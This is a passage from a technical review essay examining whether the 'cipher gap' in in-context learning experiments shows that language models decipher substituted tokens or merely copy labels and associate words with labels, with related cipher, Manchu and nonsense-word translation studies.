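Fang and colleagues report that instruction tuning also leaves the gap similar. This is true of the average over all results, which was 3.1 points for the tuned 8B model and 3.4 for the base model. However, they illustrate the claim with the results for 20 demonstrations, where the averages were 2.8 and 4.1. The biggest difference was on Amazon, where the gap with 20 demonstrations was 3.1 points for the tuned model and 7.6 for the base model. The tuned model's gap on Amazon was smaller for every number of demonstrations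 except five, but on HellaSwag it was usually larger.

The tuned model had less room to improve on Amazon, since with 20 demonstrations it scored 79.3% under the non-bijective cipher, compared with 64.7% for the base model. This explains only part of the difference. The tuned model recovered at least 15% of its lost accuracy, and the base model at least 22%. With 50 demonstrations, these lower limits are 29% and 37%. On this dataset, instruction tuning seems to reduce the benefit of a consistent key, but it doesn't remove it.

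### Shuffle rate, choice of demonstrations and nouns

The researchers also varied the shuffle rate for Llama 3.1 8B on both sets of reviews. Accuracy under the bijective cipher fell smoothly as the rate rose. On Amazon, the gap was largest at rates of about 0.4 to 0.6, as the researchers had expected, and results on SST-2 were similar.

The bijective cipher is reversible at any rate, even if every token has a surrogate, so a small gap at high rates means that the models failed at a task that was still solvable in principle. Fang and colleagues say that the task becomes ill-defined at rates above 0.7, but this is true only of the non-bijective cipher.

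Datasets are also hard to compare because the gap depends on the shuffle rate. The main comparison used rates of 0.5 and 0.6 for the reviews, where the gap is near its largest, but only 0.3 for HellaSwag and 0.1 for WinoGrande. The researchers say they chose each rate to demonstrate the gap. The gaps on HellaSwag and WinoGrande could be smaller because the tasks are harder, the shuffle rates are lower, or both. There are no results at other rates for these two datasets to separate the explanations.

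All these results used priority sampling, which favours demonstrations containing the query's ciphered tokens. With randomly chosen demonstrations, the largest plotted gaps for Llama 3.1 8B on Amazon fell from about 10 points to about 8. On SST-2 they fell from about 6 to about 4, and some gaps were negative. These drops fit the idea that models learn surrogates from the demonstrations, but the differences are small and the results from random sampling are noisy.

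In another variation, the key replaced only nouns, and replaced them only with other nouns. The ordinary cipher can put a verb where a noun should be, which scrambles the grammar as well as the meaning. Swapping nouns for nouns keeps the structure of the sentence. For Llama 3.1 8B with 20 demonstrations, the results were:

| Dataset | All tokens | Nouns only |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 29.7 → 31.9 (+2.2) | 32.1 → 33.6 (+1.5) |
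| WinoGrande | 53.7 → 55.5 (+1.8) | 54.3 → 56.7 (+2.4) |

The gap does not seem to depend on scrambled grammar, but the evidence is weak. With the noun-only cipher, the gap was smaller on one dataset and larger on the other, and both changes could be due to chance. The researchers ran this version only on the two datasets where the model was already close to guessing. Testing it on Amazon would have been more informative, because the gap there was large enough for a real change to show.

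### Looking for the key inside the model

Accuracy alone doesn't show whether a model has inferred what any surrogate stands for. Fang and colleagues therefore examined Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens, a method the blogger nostalgebraist described in 2020. A language model processes text in a series of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's output, to show which tokens would be most probable if the model stopped there.

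The probe used a much smaller cipher than the main test. On the Amazon reviews, it worked like this:

1. The researchers listed the 600 most frequent verbs, nouns and adjectives in the pool of demonstrations and picked 30 of them at random as original tokens.
2. They picked another 30 from the remaining 570 as surrogates, one for each original token. For the non-bijective version, they replaced each occurrence of an original token with a random choice from the 570.
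3. For each original token, they took 15 reviews that contained it and ciphered them to build a prompt.
4. They applied the logit lens one position before each replaced token, because that is where the model predicts the token to come.
5. They ranked the whole vocabulary by probability, with the most probable token first, and subtracted the surrogate's rank from the original token's rank.

Suppose the key replaces "love" with "today", so that a review begins "I today this". The researchers would look at the model's prediction after "I". If "love" ranked 400th and "today" ranked 900th, the difference would be −500, meaning the model still rated the ordinary English word as more likely. If the ranks were swapped, the difference would be +500.

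With a consistent key, the rank difference in the deeper layers went from negative to positive as a surrogate occurred more times, but it showed no trend with random replacements. The researchers also averaged the last layer's results in five groups of three occurrences for both Amazon and SST-2, and again the difference rose only with a consistent key. But on Amazon, the scale for the averages runs from −5,000 to 0, which suggests that the surrogates' ranks mostly came close to those of the original words without clearly surpassing them.

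The trend shows that the model assigned increasing probability to the surrogates where the original words used to be. Fang and colleagues conclude that the model learns to use the surrogate as it would use the original word. A simpler explanation is that language models tend to repeat tokens that have already appeared in the prompt. With a consistent key, "today" keeps appearing and "love" never does, so "today" should become more probable even if the model hasn't learned that it means "love". The control condition doesn't rule this out, because with random replacements each surrogate appears only occasionally. A better control would compare "today" with another surrogate that had appeared just as often but stood for a different word. If "today" were more probable than the other surrogate only where "love" would fit, that would be much better evidence of deciphering.

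The probe also doesn't test whether the model uses what it has learned when it classifies the review. This gap matters because *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that language models largely couldn't use what they had picked up from a prompt to solve further tasks, although reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps, did better. Fang and colleagues describe their trends as promising but weak, and say that the other methods they tried for examining the model, including PatchScope, were unsuccessful.

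### Replications and newer models

The six models tested all date from 2024, and the largest has 70 billion weights, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do with a ciphered prompt. No replication or results for newer models seem to have appeared by December 2026. Fang and colleagues cite limited computing resources. They also did not test large instruction-tuned models such as Gemini. They note anecdotal evidence that such models may be worse at following demonstrations, and suggest that an adapted test could include instructions.

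Theoretical work by Tong and colleagues also suggests that consistency matters. In their theory, an unfamiliar instruction does a fixed amount of harm if it stays the same throughout a prompt, and enough demonstrations can outweigh that harm. If the instructions keep changing, the harm can accumulate. Their analysis concerns the wording of instructions, not ciphered inputs.

Other cipher studies use different tasks. *Can Transformers Break Encryption Schemes via In-Context Learning?* (Korrapati, Mendoza and colleagues, 2025) gives the model pairs of ciphered and plain words and asks it to decode a new one, so the prompt directly reveals part of the key. *Rashid* (2026) describes a test that ciphers whole languages letter by letter. In that test, models could not recover the original text even when explicitly told to decipher it.

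## Whether the cipher gap measures learning

The cipher gap can measure task learning only if the prompts are new to the model and the two ciphers differ solely in whether there is a key to learn. Fang and colleagues also treat the gap as a sign that models decipher text and a practical measure of how much they learn. The prompts are new, and the gap on the review datasets is fairly good evidence that models learn something from the demonstrations. But the gap is much weaker evidence that they decipher the text, and its size is a poor guide to how much they learn.

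### New text and old skills

The ciphered reviews are almost certainly new to the model, but the English labels and the readable words still help it retrieve the task. Fang and colleagues reply that this help is the same under both ciphers, so subtracting one accuracy from the other removes it.

The cipher gap isolates learning only if the effects of retrieval and learning simply add up, and they may not. A model that has partly worked out the key can read more of each review, so it has more text to apply its existing knowledge to. The gap then reflects both abilities. The two could also interfere with each other, as Wang and colleagues suggest they do during pre-training, although their evidence is weak. If recognising a familiar task makes a model attend less to the demonstrations, the gap underestimates what it could learn. Fang and colleagues concede that a perfect separation may be unattainable,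 but this doesn't undermine their main claim, since a gap can show that some learning took place without isolating all of it.

Deciphering could also be a skill that models bring from pre-training. Web text contains word puzzles, slang and code names, and a model that predicts such text well must infer what an unfamiliar word means from its earlier uses. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that any training text in which earlier words help to predict later ones will produce some kind of in-context learning. Its simplest example is a network trained to repeat a piece of information after a delay, which can then do the same with inputs it has never seen. Richer examples include working out what a pronoun refers to and learning from demonstrations. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* similarly describes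 models as acquiring a learning algorithm in pre-training and applying it to the data in a prompt.

Korrapati and colleagues showed that a transformer can learn to decipher in this way. They trained one on prompts that alternated ciphered and plain letters, with a new key for each prompt. There are about 2⁸⁸ possible keys for 26 letters, so memorising keys was useless. The transformer learned to work out each new key from the prompt. It often deciphered letters correctly even when the prompt had not paired them with their originals, apparently because it had learned how common each letter is in English.

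The cipher gap can show that a model learned something about a particular key, because information about the key can come only from the prompt. It can't show that the model learned how to decipher from 20 demonstrations, since that skill may come from pre-training. A codebreaker also brings old skills to every message but still has to find the new key. If every skill with a basis in pre-training counted as retrieval, nothing a model does with a prompt would count as learning, and the distinction would be useless.

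### What else differs between the two ciphers

Fang and colleagues write that the ciphers differ only in how they map tokens. But random replacement removes two properties of the key at once. One is consistency, meaning that a word always gets the same surrogate. The other is reversibility, meaning that no two words share a surrogate. Their formal argument is about reversibility, but consistency may be what helps the model. They don't discuss this possibility or test it. Two other ciphers would separate the properties:

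| Cipher | Same surrogate every time? | Reversible with the full key? | What the prompt can teach about surrogates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bijective | Yes | Yes | What "today" means and which label it goes with |
| Many-to-one: "love" and "enjoy" both become "today" | Yes | No | That "today" goes with favourable reviews |
| Rotating: each "love" gets the next surrogate from a list reserved for it | No | Yes | Almost nothing, because the query's surrogates are new |
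| Non-bijective | No | No | Nothing |

The rotating cipher is reversible for anyone who has the lists, but a model can't learn the lists from a prompt in which no surrogate occurs twice. The many-to-one cipher is irreversible, but reviews enciphered with it can still be judged. Reversibility is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for learning the task from demonstrations. If the gap stayed the same when the key merged words with similar meanings, the model would not need a reversible key. Researchers could check this by merging opposites such as "love" and "hate", which should remove most of the gap.

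The ciphers may also differ in how common their surrogates are. If the researchers' code follows the published formula, the control prompts are full of rare tokens, which may lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to the key. Drawing random surrogates from the matching frequency group would solve this.

Even common surrogates could do harm if they keep changing. In the theory by Tong and colleagues, inconsistent instructions accumulate harm that consistent ones do not, and the same might be true of inconsistent surrogates. Part of the gap would then come from disruption in the control condition, not from learning in the bijective condition. Replacing every ciphered token with the same blank would test this, because blanks give the model nothing to learn and no misleading words. If a model did as well with blanks as with the bijective cipher, there would be no reason to think it had learned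 the key.

In HellaSwag and WinoGrande, some words also appear in both the question and the options, and only the bijective cipher preserves these matches. According to the survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), models answering questions about a text may anchor on words that appear in both the question and the text. Using one fixed key for the questions and another for the options would remove the matches. Both keys would still be learnable, but a shared word would no longer look the same in both places.

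### Copying labels from similar demonstrations

Priority sampling adds another difference between the ciphers. It usually ensures that at least one demonstration shares a word with the query, such as "love". The bijective cipher replaces "love" with the same word in both places, say "today", while the non-bijective cipher almost never gives the two occurrences the same replacement. Under the bijective cipher, a model could therefore copy the label of the demonstration that shares a token with the query. This would often work, because reviews that share a word like "love" or "refund" tend to have the same label.

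Fang and colleagues don't raise this objection, but a gap remained with randomly chosen demonstrations. This partly answers the objection, because it shows that priority sampling is not the only source of the gap. Random sampling doesn't prevent copying, though, because many words will appear in the demonstrations anyway. A word found in 10% of reviews has an 88% chance of appearing in at least one of 20 random demonstrations, and a word found in 1% has an 18% chance. Random sampling therefore mostly removes matches on rarer words.

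There is good evidence that models sometimes copy the label of a similar demonstration. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024) tested eight models with up to 40 billion weights. They counted a task as recognised if the logit lens showed a word such as "capital" becoming probable at the label "Berlin". They then put the query itself among the demonstrations, with a wrong label. On two datasets that failed the recognition test, one on types of question and one on emotions, models usually repeated the wrong label, and larger models did so more often. On tasks that passed, including SST-2, the wrong label made models less accurate but did not fully determine their answers. On these tasks, larger models relied more on what they had learned in pretraining.

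This suggests that copying has less influence on film reviews than on less familiar tasks. However, the recognition result for SST-2 comes from a single prompt in plain English, so it doesn't show that a model still recognises the task when half the vocabulary is in cipher. A model that doesn't recognise it may fall back on copying. The result also counted as a success if the word "positive" became probable at the label "negative", which could happen just because the two words are opposites.

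In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues tested whether models match a query to demonstrations by shared words or by shared meaning. For the query "The actor's performance is truly mesmerizing", one demonstration called the performance "truly forgettable" and another praised the actor in different words. Each kind of demonstration, including unrelated sentences, had its own arbitrary label. Models chose the paraphrase's label most often, but they chose the label of the sentence with similar wording and the opposite meaning far more often than the label of an unrelated sentence. Models may rely on shared tokens more than usual in a ciphered prompt, where shared meaning is hard to detect but shared tokens are still obvious. However, the opposite-meaning demonstrations shared most of their words with the query, whereas priority sampling guarantees only one shared word.

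More recent work shows that some models can do more than copy. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gave models invented words with endings that stood for properties. In one prompt, "-or" means big, "-um" means one and "-nak" means many. The model sees "big one zud = zud-or-um" and must supply the form for "big many wug", a combination the prompt never shows. Following the rules gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

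Six of the 17 models gave the copied answer at least 70% of the probability shared by these two answers, eight gave it 30% or less, and three were in between. Size did not decide the outcome, since Pythia with 12 billion weights copied and Qwen3 with 1.7 billion followed the rules. Qwen2.5 7B, one of the models in the cipher test, gave the copied answer 2%. In a separate part of the research, Llama 3.1 8B also favoured the rules.

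So at least two of the models with a cipher gap can follow rules from a prompt when a similar example points to a different answer, which makes it less likely that they can only copy. But the endings task has four endings, and separate lines in the prompt show what each one means, while the cipher test has thousands of surrogates and never shows what any of them stands for.

Yang and colleagues also stopped models from reading a chosen part of the prompt at the point where they produce the answer, a method that could settle the matter for ciphers. When they blocked the closest example's ending, Pythia 2.8B switched from copying to the rule-based answer. When they blocked the word "many" in the query, Qwen3 8B switched the other way. One could block the demonstrations that share a surrogate with a ciphered query in the same way. If blocking just one of them removed the benefit of a consistent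 key, the model was probably copying that demonstration's label. If the benefit faded gradually as more were blocked, the model was probably combining evidence from several.

Copying a label does not always rule out learning, though. The models Gao and Gao examined also copied a label from the demonstrations, but they selected it by the sentence's class rather than its wording. In one experiment, replacing a demonstration with a sentence of the other class cut the odds of the right answer by a factor of about 18, while replacing it with a different sentence of the same class hardly changed them. To select labels this way with ciphered reviews, a model would first have to classify a query whose words are partly hidden, and it might have learned to do that from the prompt.

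### Associating words with labels

A model can also combine evidence from several demonstrations without deciphering anything. Suppose the key turns "love" into "today", and a prompt has five positive and five negative demonstrations. "Today" appears in three of the positive ones and none of the negative ones. A simple statistical classifier can estimate how often the word occurs in each kind of review. To avoid concluding from five reviews that "today" never occurs in negative ones, it adds one imaginary review with the word and one without it to each group. This is called add-one smoothing:

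```
share of positive reviews with "today"  =  (3 + 1) / (5 + 2)  =  4/7
share of negative reviews with "today"  =  (0 + 1) / (5 + 2)  =  1/7
odds in favour of "positive"            =  4 to 1
```

If the query contains "today" and no other useful word, the classifier predicts "positive" with 80% confidence. The calculation doesn't use the meaning of "today". Under the non-bijective cipher, the three occurrences of "love" would become three different tokens, and the one in the query would become a fourth. That fourth token would not have appeared in any demonstration, so the odds would be 1 to 1 and the classifier would show a cipher gap.

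A classifier that only counts tokens is exactly as accurate on bijective text as on plain English, because renaming the words doesn't change the counts. It doesn't know English, so it can't be deciphering the text. A cipher gap alone therefore can't show that a model is deciphering. Fang and colleagues don't make this comparison, although they accept that a model may only need to learn whether a surrogate is favourable. Running such a classifier on their prompts would take little compute and would show how large a gap counting alone produces.

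Language models do pick up such associations. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) gave models four demonstrations and added a neutral word or sentence to every one with a particular label. They then added the same text to queries whose correct label was different. Adding a single common word cut GPT-2 large's accuracy on one set of film reviews from 63% to 22%. On SST-2, the accuracy of OPT with 13 billion weights fell from 96% to 75%. Adding the text to the queries alone changed accuracy by less than 4 points, so the loss came from the association in the prompt. One demonstration with the added text was enough to have an effect.

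These are old models, and the added text was conspicuous because it always came at the end. Associations in ordinary text may be weaker. *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models* (2023) used prompts of eight demonstrations in which a concept, such as service in restaurant reviews, always went with one label. This shifted the models' predictions, but average accuracy fell by less than one point. However, the models could read those reviews, so they had better evidence to use. The associations may matter more when a cipher hides much of that evidence.

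The results also fit association better than deciphering. On HellaSwag and WinoGrande, the answer is the number of an option, and the presence of "ferry", which stands for "home", doesn't generally make option 1 more likely than option 2. Counting which words appear with which labels is therefore useless on these datasets, while deciphering would still help. The gap was clear on the reviews and mostly tiny on the other two datasets, although their greater difficulty and lower shuffle rates could also explain the difference.

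*Rashid* supports the view that models can benefit from ciphered text without deciphering it. The researchers reasoned that if the model were undoing their cipher, it should do nearly as well as on the original language, but it didn't. When asked to identify the hidden language, the model consistently guessed English for Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French. They concluded that any success came from learning the ciphered language as presented. Their test is harder in one respect, because the model isn't told the underlying language, but comparing results with unciphered accuracy would be just as useful for ciphered reviews.

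Whether associating "today" with "positive" counts as task learning depends on the definition. It does under Pan and colleagues' definition, because the prediction depends on which label goes with which review, and pre-training can't have taught the model that "today" is a sign of praise. It also does under Lin and Lee's, because the smoothing in the example acts as a weak prior, and three real occurrences move the estimate well away from it. In the theory by Xie and colleagues, a model can only select concepts from its pre-training, so it could not make this association unless one of those concepts was something like "text in which an arbitrary word signals the label".

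*Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?* would probably lead to the opposite conclusion, since it treats finding a matching example and copying its label as retrieval. Pan and colleagues' caveat about advanced recognition could also apply, because "favourable word" is an old concept. On most definitions, however, the association is a modest kind of learning. The model learns a fact about how a word is used in this prompt, but doesn't have to learn a new kind of task or a cipher key.

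To show deciphering, a test needs queries that counting and deciphering would answer differently. Negation would work well. Suppose the key turns "not" into "river" and leaves "bad" unchanged, so that "not bad at all" becomes "river bad at all". "Not" is probably more common in complaints, so a model that only counts would treat both "river" and "bad" as unfavourable and answer "negative". A model that had worked out how "river" is used would answer "positive". A test could also ask about something other than the labels. For example, after 20 ciphered beauty-product reviews labelled by sentiment, the query could ask whether the product is a shampoo or a lipstick. This follows Lampinen and colleagues' suggestion that researchers study how flexibly models apply what they have learned from a prompt, as well as whether they learn it.

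### The size of the gap

Even if the gap came entirely from learning, its size would depend on how well the model does without the key. Scores near chance can hide learning if the task itself is too hard for the model, and high scores leave little room for a gap. Suppose that learning the key multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.5:

| Accuracy without the key | Accuracy with the key | Gap |
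|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 10.0 points |
| 80% | 85.7% | 5.7 points |
| 95% | 96.6% | 1.6 points |

By one reasonable measure, the benefit is the same in all three rows, but the gap in the first row is six times the gap in the last. Comparing odds corrects for this. On Amazon with 20 demonstrations, the consistent key multiplied Llama 3.1 8B's odds of a correct answer by 1.42 and Gemma 2's by 1.35, so the two models differ much less by this measure than by their gaps.

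Even with this correction, the larger model benefits little more than the smaller one. Averaged over the four datasets and six numbers of demonstrations, the consistent key multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B and 1.17 for the 8B model. The larger model gained slightly more on three datasets and less on Amazon. Fang and colleagues report only the differences in accuracy, which could hide a greater benefit for the 70B model because it starts from a higher accuracy. The odds lead to the same conclusion, however, so a ceiling on accuracy does not explain why the gap does not grow with model size.

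This conflicts with the label tests by Pan and colleagues, in which larger models learned much more from the demonstrations. If both tests measure one general ability to learn from a prompt, scores on both should improve with model size. Copying and word association don't easily explain the flat result either, since Tang and colleagues found that larger models relied more on shortcuts, and Zhao and colleagues found that models copied more when they did not recognise the task.

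One possible explanation is that larger models get more out of the readable words and so need the surrogates less. Zhao and colleagues saw something similar on familiar tasks, where larger models relied more on prior knowledge when a demonstration had a wrong label. If so, the gap should grow with model size when the cipher hides more of the useful words or when the task is less familiar than judging reviews.

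The tests may also measure different abilities. Yang and colleagues trained SmolLM2, a model with 1.7 billion weights, on exercises that required it to apply a definition from the text. Its accuracy with made-up labels rose by 17.6 points on a set of question types, but it did no better on the endings task. In another experiment, 3% of the training text consisted of definitions of invented endings followed by questions that required them. The model had almost never produced the missing form before this training, and nearly always did afterward. If the abilities to use new labels and to combine new endings improve separately, there is no reason to expect the ability to learn surrogates to improve with either. Comparing two Llama models isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations, and a series with more sizes would be a better test.

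### Crossing the ciphers with true and shuffled labels

A single experiment could address several of these objections by combining the cipher test with the older random-label test. The researchers would test both ciphers, first with the true labels and then with those labels shuffled among the demonstrations. Shuffling is better than drawing labels at random because it keeps the same number of positive and negative labels in the prompt. Only the pairing of inputs and labels changes, as in Pan and colleagues' definition of retrieval. The researchers would score all answers against the query's true label.

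Fang and colleagues did not run this experiment. On the review datasets, where they found a clear gap with true labels, the possible results with shuffled labels would point to different explanations:

| Cipher gap with shuffled labels | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| About zero | The gap depends on the pairing of reviews and labels, as it would if the model associates surrogates with labels |
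| Negative | The model associates surrogates with labels strongly enough for false associations to mislead it |
| As large as with true labels | The pairing doesn't matter, so the model either deciphers surrogates from the surrounding words or suffers from the changing tokens in the control |
| Positive but smaller | The pairing accounts for part of the gap, and something else accounts for the rest |

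A negative gap is possible because shuffled labels create patterns by chance. "Today" might appear in three demonstrations labeled negative and none labeled positive. Under the bijective cipher, its surrogate would favour the wrong answer in a positive query. Chance patterns favour the right answer as often as the wrong one, but the readable words favour the right answer more often than not. Chance patterns therefore lower accuracy on balance when they outweigh the readable words. Under the non-bijective cipher, the query's surrogates are new, so no such patterns apply to them.

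If the gap were as large with shuffled labels, the blank control would help separate the two remaining explanations. A model should do better with a consistent key than with blanks if it deciphers surrogates from the surrounding words, but equally well with either if the changing tokens alone lower its accuracy. If the gap were instead about zero, the negation test could show whether the model had learned anything about a surrogate beyond the label it goes with.

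The experiment is feasible on the reviews but would require many more answers on WinoGrande. With 3,000 independent answers in each condition, the standard error is about 1.2 points for one cipher gap and about 1.7 for the difference between two gaps. If a 5-point gap disappeared when the labels were shuffled, the change would be about three standard errors, which is large enough to detect. Detecting the disappearance of a 1-point gap with the same confidence would take about 25 times as many answers.

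## Other tests with ciphers and invented words

The cipher gap leaves open whether models decipher the text, and how well they would do if the prompt gave away part of the key. Other tests with ciphers and invented words bear on both questions. They differ in what they disguise, what they leave intact and what help the prompt gives:

| Material | Disguised part | Intact part | Help in the prompt |
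|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews and puzzles in a token cipher | A share of the tokens | The other tokens and the labels | Labelled examples |
| Foreign languages in a letter cipher | Every letter | Spaces, punctuation and word order | Dictionary entries, translated examples, sometimes grammar notes |
| English with nonsense words | Most or all content words, such as nouns and verbs | Function words such as "the" and "if", endings such as "-ed", word order | An instruction to translate |
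| Invented languages | Nothing | The whole prompt, in English | Rules, without examples of the output |
| Letter puzzles for specially trained models | Every letter | Spaces and punctuation, in some tests | Pairs of ciphered and plain letters, or nothing |

### Ten languages in a letter cipher

*Rashid* uses a cipher to study how models handle languages that are new to them. Real languages of that kind lack good dictionaries, test sets and people who can judge the translations, so *Rashid* starts from ten well-documented languages, including Spanish, Hindi, Turkish and Vietnamese. It replaces each letter with another according to a random key, swapping vowels only with vowels and consonants only with consonants. It then gives each ciphered language an invented name and tells the model that the language is newly discovered. In "Serra", which is ciphered Spanish, "mi hermano vino" (my brother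 came) becomes "ñi golñífó difó".

A letter cipher preserves more of a language than a token cipher. The token cipher in ICL CIPHERS could map "film" and "films" to unrelated surrogates, but under a letter cipher a word and its plural still look alike.

When the prompt contained only the ciphered text, GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, wrote fluent English unrelated to the text. Given a ciphered remark about not even needing a library, it wrote "The wise river carries stories to the distant mountains." It evidently had no knowledge of the ciphered language.

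GPT-5.1 could not undo the cipher either, even with dictionary entries, examples and step-by-step instructions for deciphering. When it tried to decipher 150 passages from five of the languages, its translations into English averaged 36 on chrF, a 100-point measure of how many short letter sequences a translation shares with a reference. It averaged 42 when it translated without trying to decipher, and 61 on the original languages.

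This check covers one model and fairly short passages. The researchers acknowledge that a model might break the cipher with suitable training, more text or more specific instructions, and newer models might too.

The fullest of the existing translation methods that they tested gave GPT-5.1 four kinds of help:

- dictionary entries for the words in the passage, including their base forms
- three translated examples, chosen for their similarity to the passage
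- the part of speech, tense, number and other features of each word
- a short description of the language's word order and grammar

Most of the resulting translations were still unusable. The researchers scored them with GEMBA-MQM, in which a language model lists the errors in a translation. Each minor error adds 5 points, each major error 10 and each critical error 25, up to a maximum of 25, so lower scores are better. Only 11.9% of the translations into English and 1% of those from English scored below 25.

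Because of the cap, a translation with one critical error scores the same as one with ten, so some improvements don't change the score. Scores on other measures rose as the researchers added help, but mainly for translation into English. A model translating into English can arrange the words into a sensible sentence if it knows roughly what they mean, but to translate out of English it has to produce the right word forms in an unfamiliar order.

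The judge was also a language model, which can make mistakes. The researchers read samples in Marathi and French and found the judge sometimes too strict about style, but agreed that most translations from English were unusable.

Some errors came from the help itself. For "firm famous for sausage", the dictionary supplied the wrong sense of "firm", and the French output, once deciphered, meant "farm celebrity for sausage". In other cases, the model did not use the help. For example, it translated a Turkish phrase meaning "according to the solar panels" as "solar panels", although the prompt contained the missing word.

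### Better dictionaries and a related language

The researchers then tried two strategies. The first was a nearly complete dictionary, which they simulated by running single words through Google Translate. Unlike an ordinary dictionary, it covered almost every inflected form. Translations into English improved, and those from German gained more than 10 points on xCOMET, a trained measure of translation quality. Translations from English remained poor or nonsensical.

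The second strategy was for translation out of English and used a related language as an intermediate step. To reach ciphered Hindi, for example, the researchers first had the English translated into ordinary Marathi. The model then translated the Marathi, using dictionary entries and examples that linked it to ciphered Hindi. Automatic scores rose only slightly, but when the researchers compared the word order of 50 pairs of outputs, the new strategy did better in all three languages they judged. It helped Hindi and Marathi more than French, whose word order is already close to that of English.

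Much of this second gain comes from existing knowledge. The Marathi sentence already has suitable word order and idioms, so the model no longer has to learn them from the grammar notes.

GPT-5.1 also answered multiple-choice questions, judged whether one sentence follows from another and chose endings for stories, all in the ciphered languages. Examples helped, but grammar notes did not. The model did best when it translated each item into English before answering. Translating added no information, so the model must have been failing to use some of what it had when it answered directly. The models in the ICL CIPHERS test also answered directly, so their scores may understate what they had learned about the key.

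In *Rashid*, GPT-5.1 already knew how to translate, and the dictionary told it what most of the words meant. Ciphered reviews come with no dictionary, so a model has to infer anything it learns about a surrogate. The *Rashid* results show that a model can use new information about a language, but they give little evidence of how well it could discover that information from examples.

### Manchu with and without a cipher

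An earlier paper, *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (Pei, Liu and colleagues, 2025), used a cipher to find out how much models already knew about Manchu, a critically endangered language of northeast China. Manchu was once an official language of the Qing dynasty, and it has good dictionaries and grammars. A model that translates it well with their help may also be relying partly on Manchu text in its training data.

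To remove that knowledge, the researchers replaced each vowel with the next vowel and each consonant with the next consonant, so that "amban" became "encep". They did this to all the Manchu in the prompt, including the dictionary entries and examples, and left the English unchanged. They then compared how GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and four Llama 3 models translated ciphered and ordinary Manchu.

Every model tended to do slightly worse with the cipher. DeepSeek-V3's performance dropped the most, perhaps because its large Chinese training corpus contained more Manchu. Pei and colleagues conclude that the models knew some Manchu but relied mainly on the prompt.

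This fixed shift is much easier to break than a random key, and the researchers didn't test whether the models had detected it. But a model that undid the cipher would only recover ordinary Manchu, which it could hardly translate without help. Part of the drop may also come from the tokenizer, which may split ciphered words into less convenient pieces. If so, the models' knowledge of Manchu was even smaller than the drop suggests.

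The experiment also shows which parts of the prompt mattered. The table gives GPT-4o's results on 337 sentences of ordinary Manchu. SBERT measures how similar a translation is in meaning to a reference translation, and BLEU measures how much of the wording they share. Both scores are out of 100.

| Contents of the prompt | BLEU | SBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Manchu sentence, split into stems and endings | 3.10 | 33.49 |
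| Fullest dictionary entries added | 7.55 | 61.07 |
| Dictionary and ten random examples | 7.66 | 60.85 |
| Dictionary and ten similar examples | 8.84 | 61.35 |
| Dictionary, similar examples and the most detailed grammar notes | 8.90 | 60.40 |

The dictionary accounted for nearly all the improvement in meaning. Similar examples improved the wording, while random examples and grammar notes made little difference. Instructions to analyse the sentence step by step made the translations slightly worse. The "in-context learning" that Pei and colleagues credit is therefore mostly the use of dictionary entries, with a much smaller contribution from the demonstrations.

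Larger Llama models did better with both ordinary and ciphered Manchu. The researchers see this as further evidence of in-context learning, because the Llama models had the same training data. The cipher gap, by contrast, was no larger for the 70-billion-weight Llama than for the 8-billion one. One likely reason for the difference is that reading a dictionary is easier than inferring a key. Another is that the smallest models were bad at following instructions, and the 1-billion-weight model often gave no usable translation.

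### English with nonsense words

Models can sometimes work out what unfamiliar words mean without a dictionary or any examples. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) replace most or all of a passage's content words with nonsense strings, but keep the word order, the function words and endings such as "-ing" and "-ed". They then ask a model to translate the passage into ordinary English. Lewis Carroll's nonsense poem "Jabberwocky" inspired the method.

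One passage, from an unpublished story, contains the sentence "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", which could mean almost anything by itself. Given the rest of the passage, also full of nonsense words, a model translated it as "He dragged a spare chair", where the original had "a second chair". Each use of "zawk" narrows what the word can mean. Earlier in the passage, for example, a woman "ghunged up a staught zawk, and thwuiffed down", which is structured like "pulled up a chair and sat down".

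The results on other passages were less exact but still kept much of the sense:

- A passage explained that US federal law overrides conflicting state laws, with a Massachusetts law on hearing-aid labels as its example. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recovered the legal principle but wrote about labels on cigarettes.
- A news item from the sports broadcaster ESPN said that a player had "88 receptions for 884 yards". Gemini recovered this phrase, helped by the numbers, which the researchers had left in place. But it named the wrong teams and turned seven mediocre years into seasons of steady growth.
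- A Reddit user asked whether a Dutch breakfast bacon is safe to eat raw. OpenAI's o3 produced a question about whether the flavour enhancer MSG is safe. When the researchers restored the single word "Netherlands", it produced a question about Dutch smoked beef.

The legal passage came from a published paper, so it could have been in the training data. The ESPN and Reddit passages could not have been, because the researchers used them in tests within a few days of publication.

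These prompts contain no labelled pairs, so a model can't learn from them which output goes with which input. It can recover "chair" or "federal law" only by using what it learned in training about how English sentences, stories and legal explanations usually go. A model may still infer something new about "zawk" from its repeated use in the prompt, but this isn't task learning as Pan and colleagues define it.

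In a more extreme version of the test, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas replaced every content word in the legal passage with "BLANK", so that it began "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK". Gemini 3 Pro again recovered the principle that federal law overrides state law, and it named Massachusetts, which suggests that the nonsense words themselves may contribute little. But it wrote about cigarettes instead of hearing aids, presumably because cigarette warnings are a more familiar subject.

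With blanks, a model has no consistent word whose meaning it could infer, so it must rely on the remaining structure and what it already knows. Comparing blanks with nonsense words on many passages would show how much consistent replacements help. The published examples don't allow this comparison, because the two versions of the legal passage went to different Gemini models. The researchers also tested 150 longer passages, but their full results are still to come.

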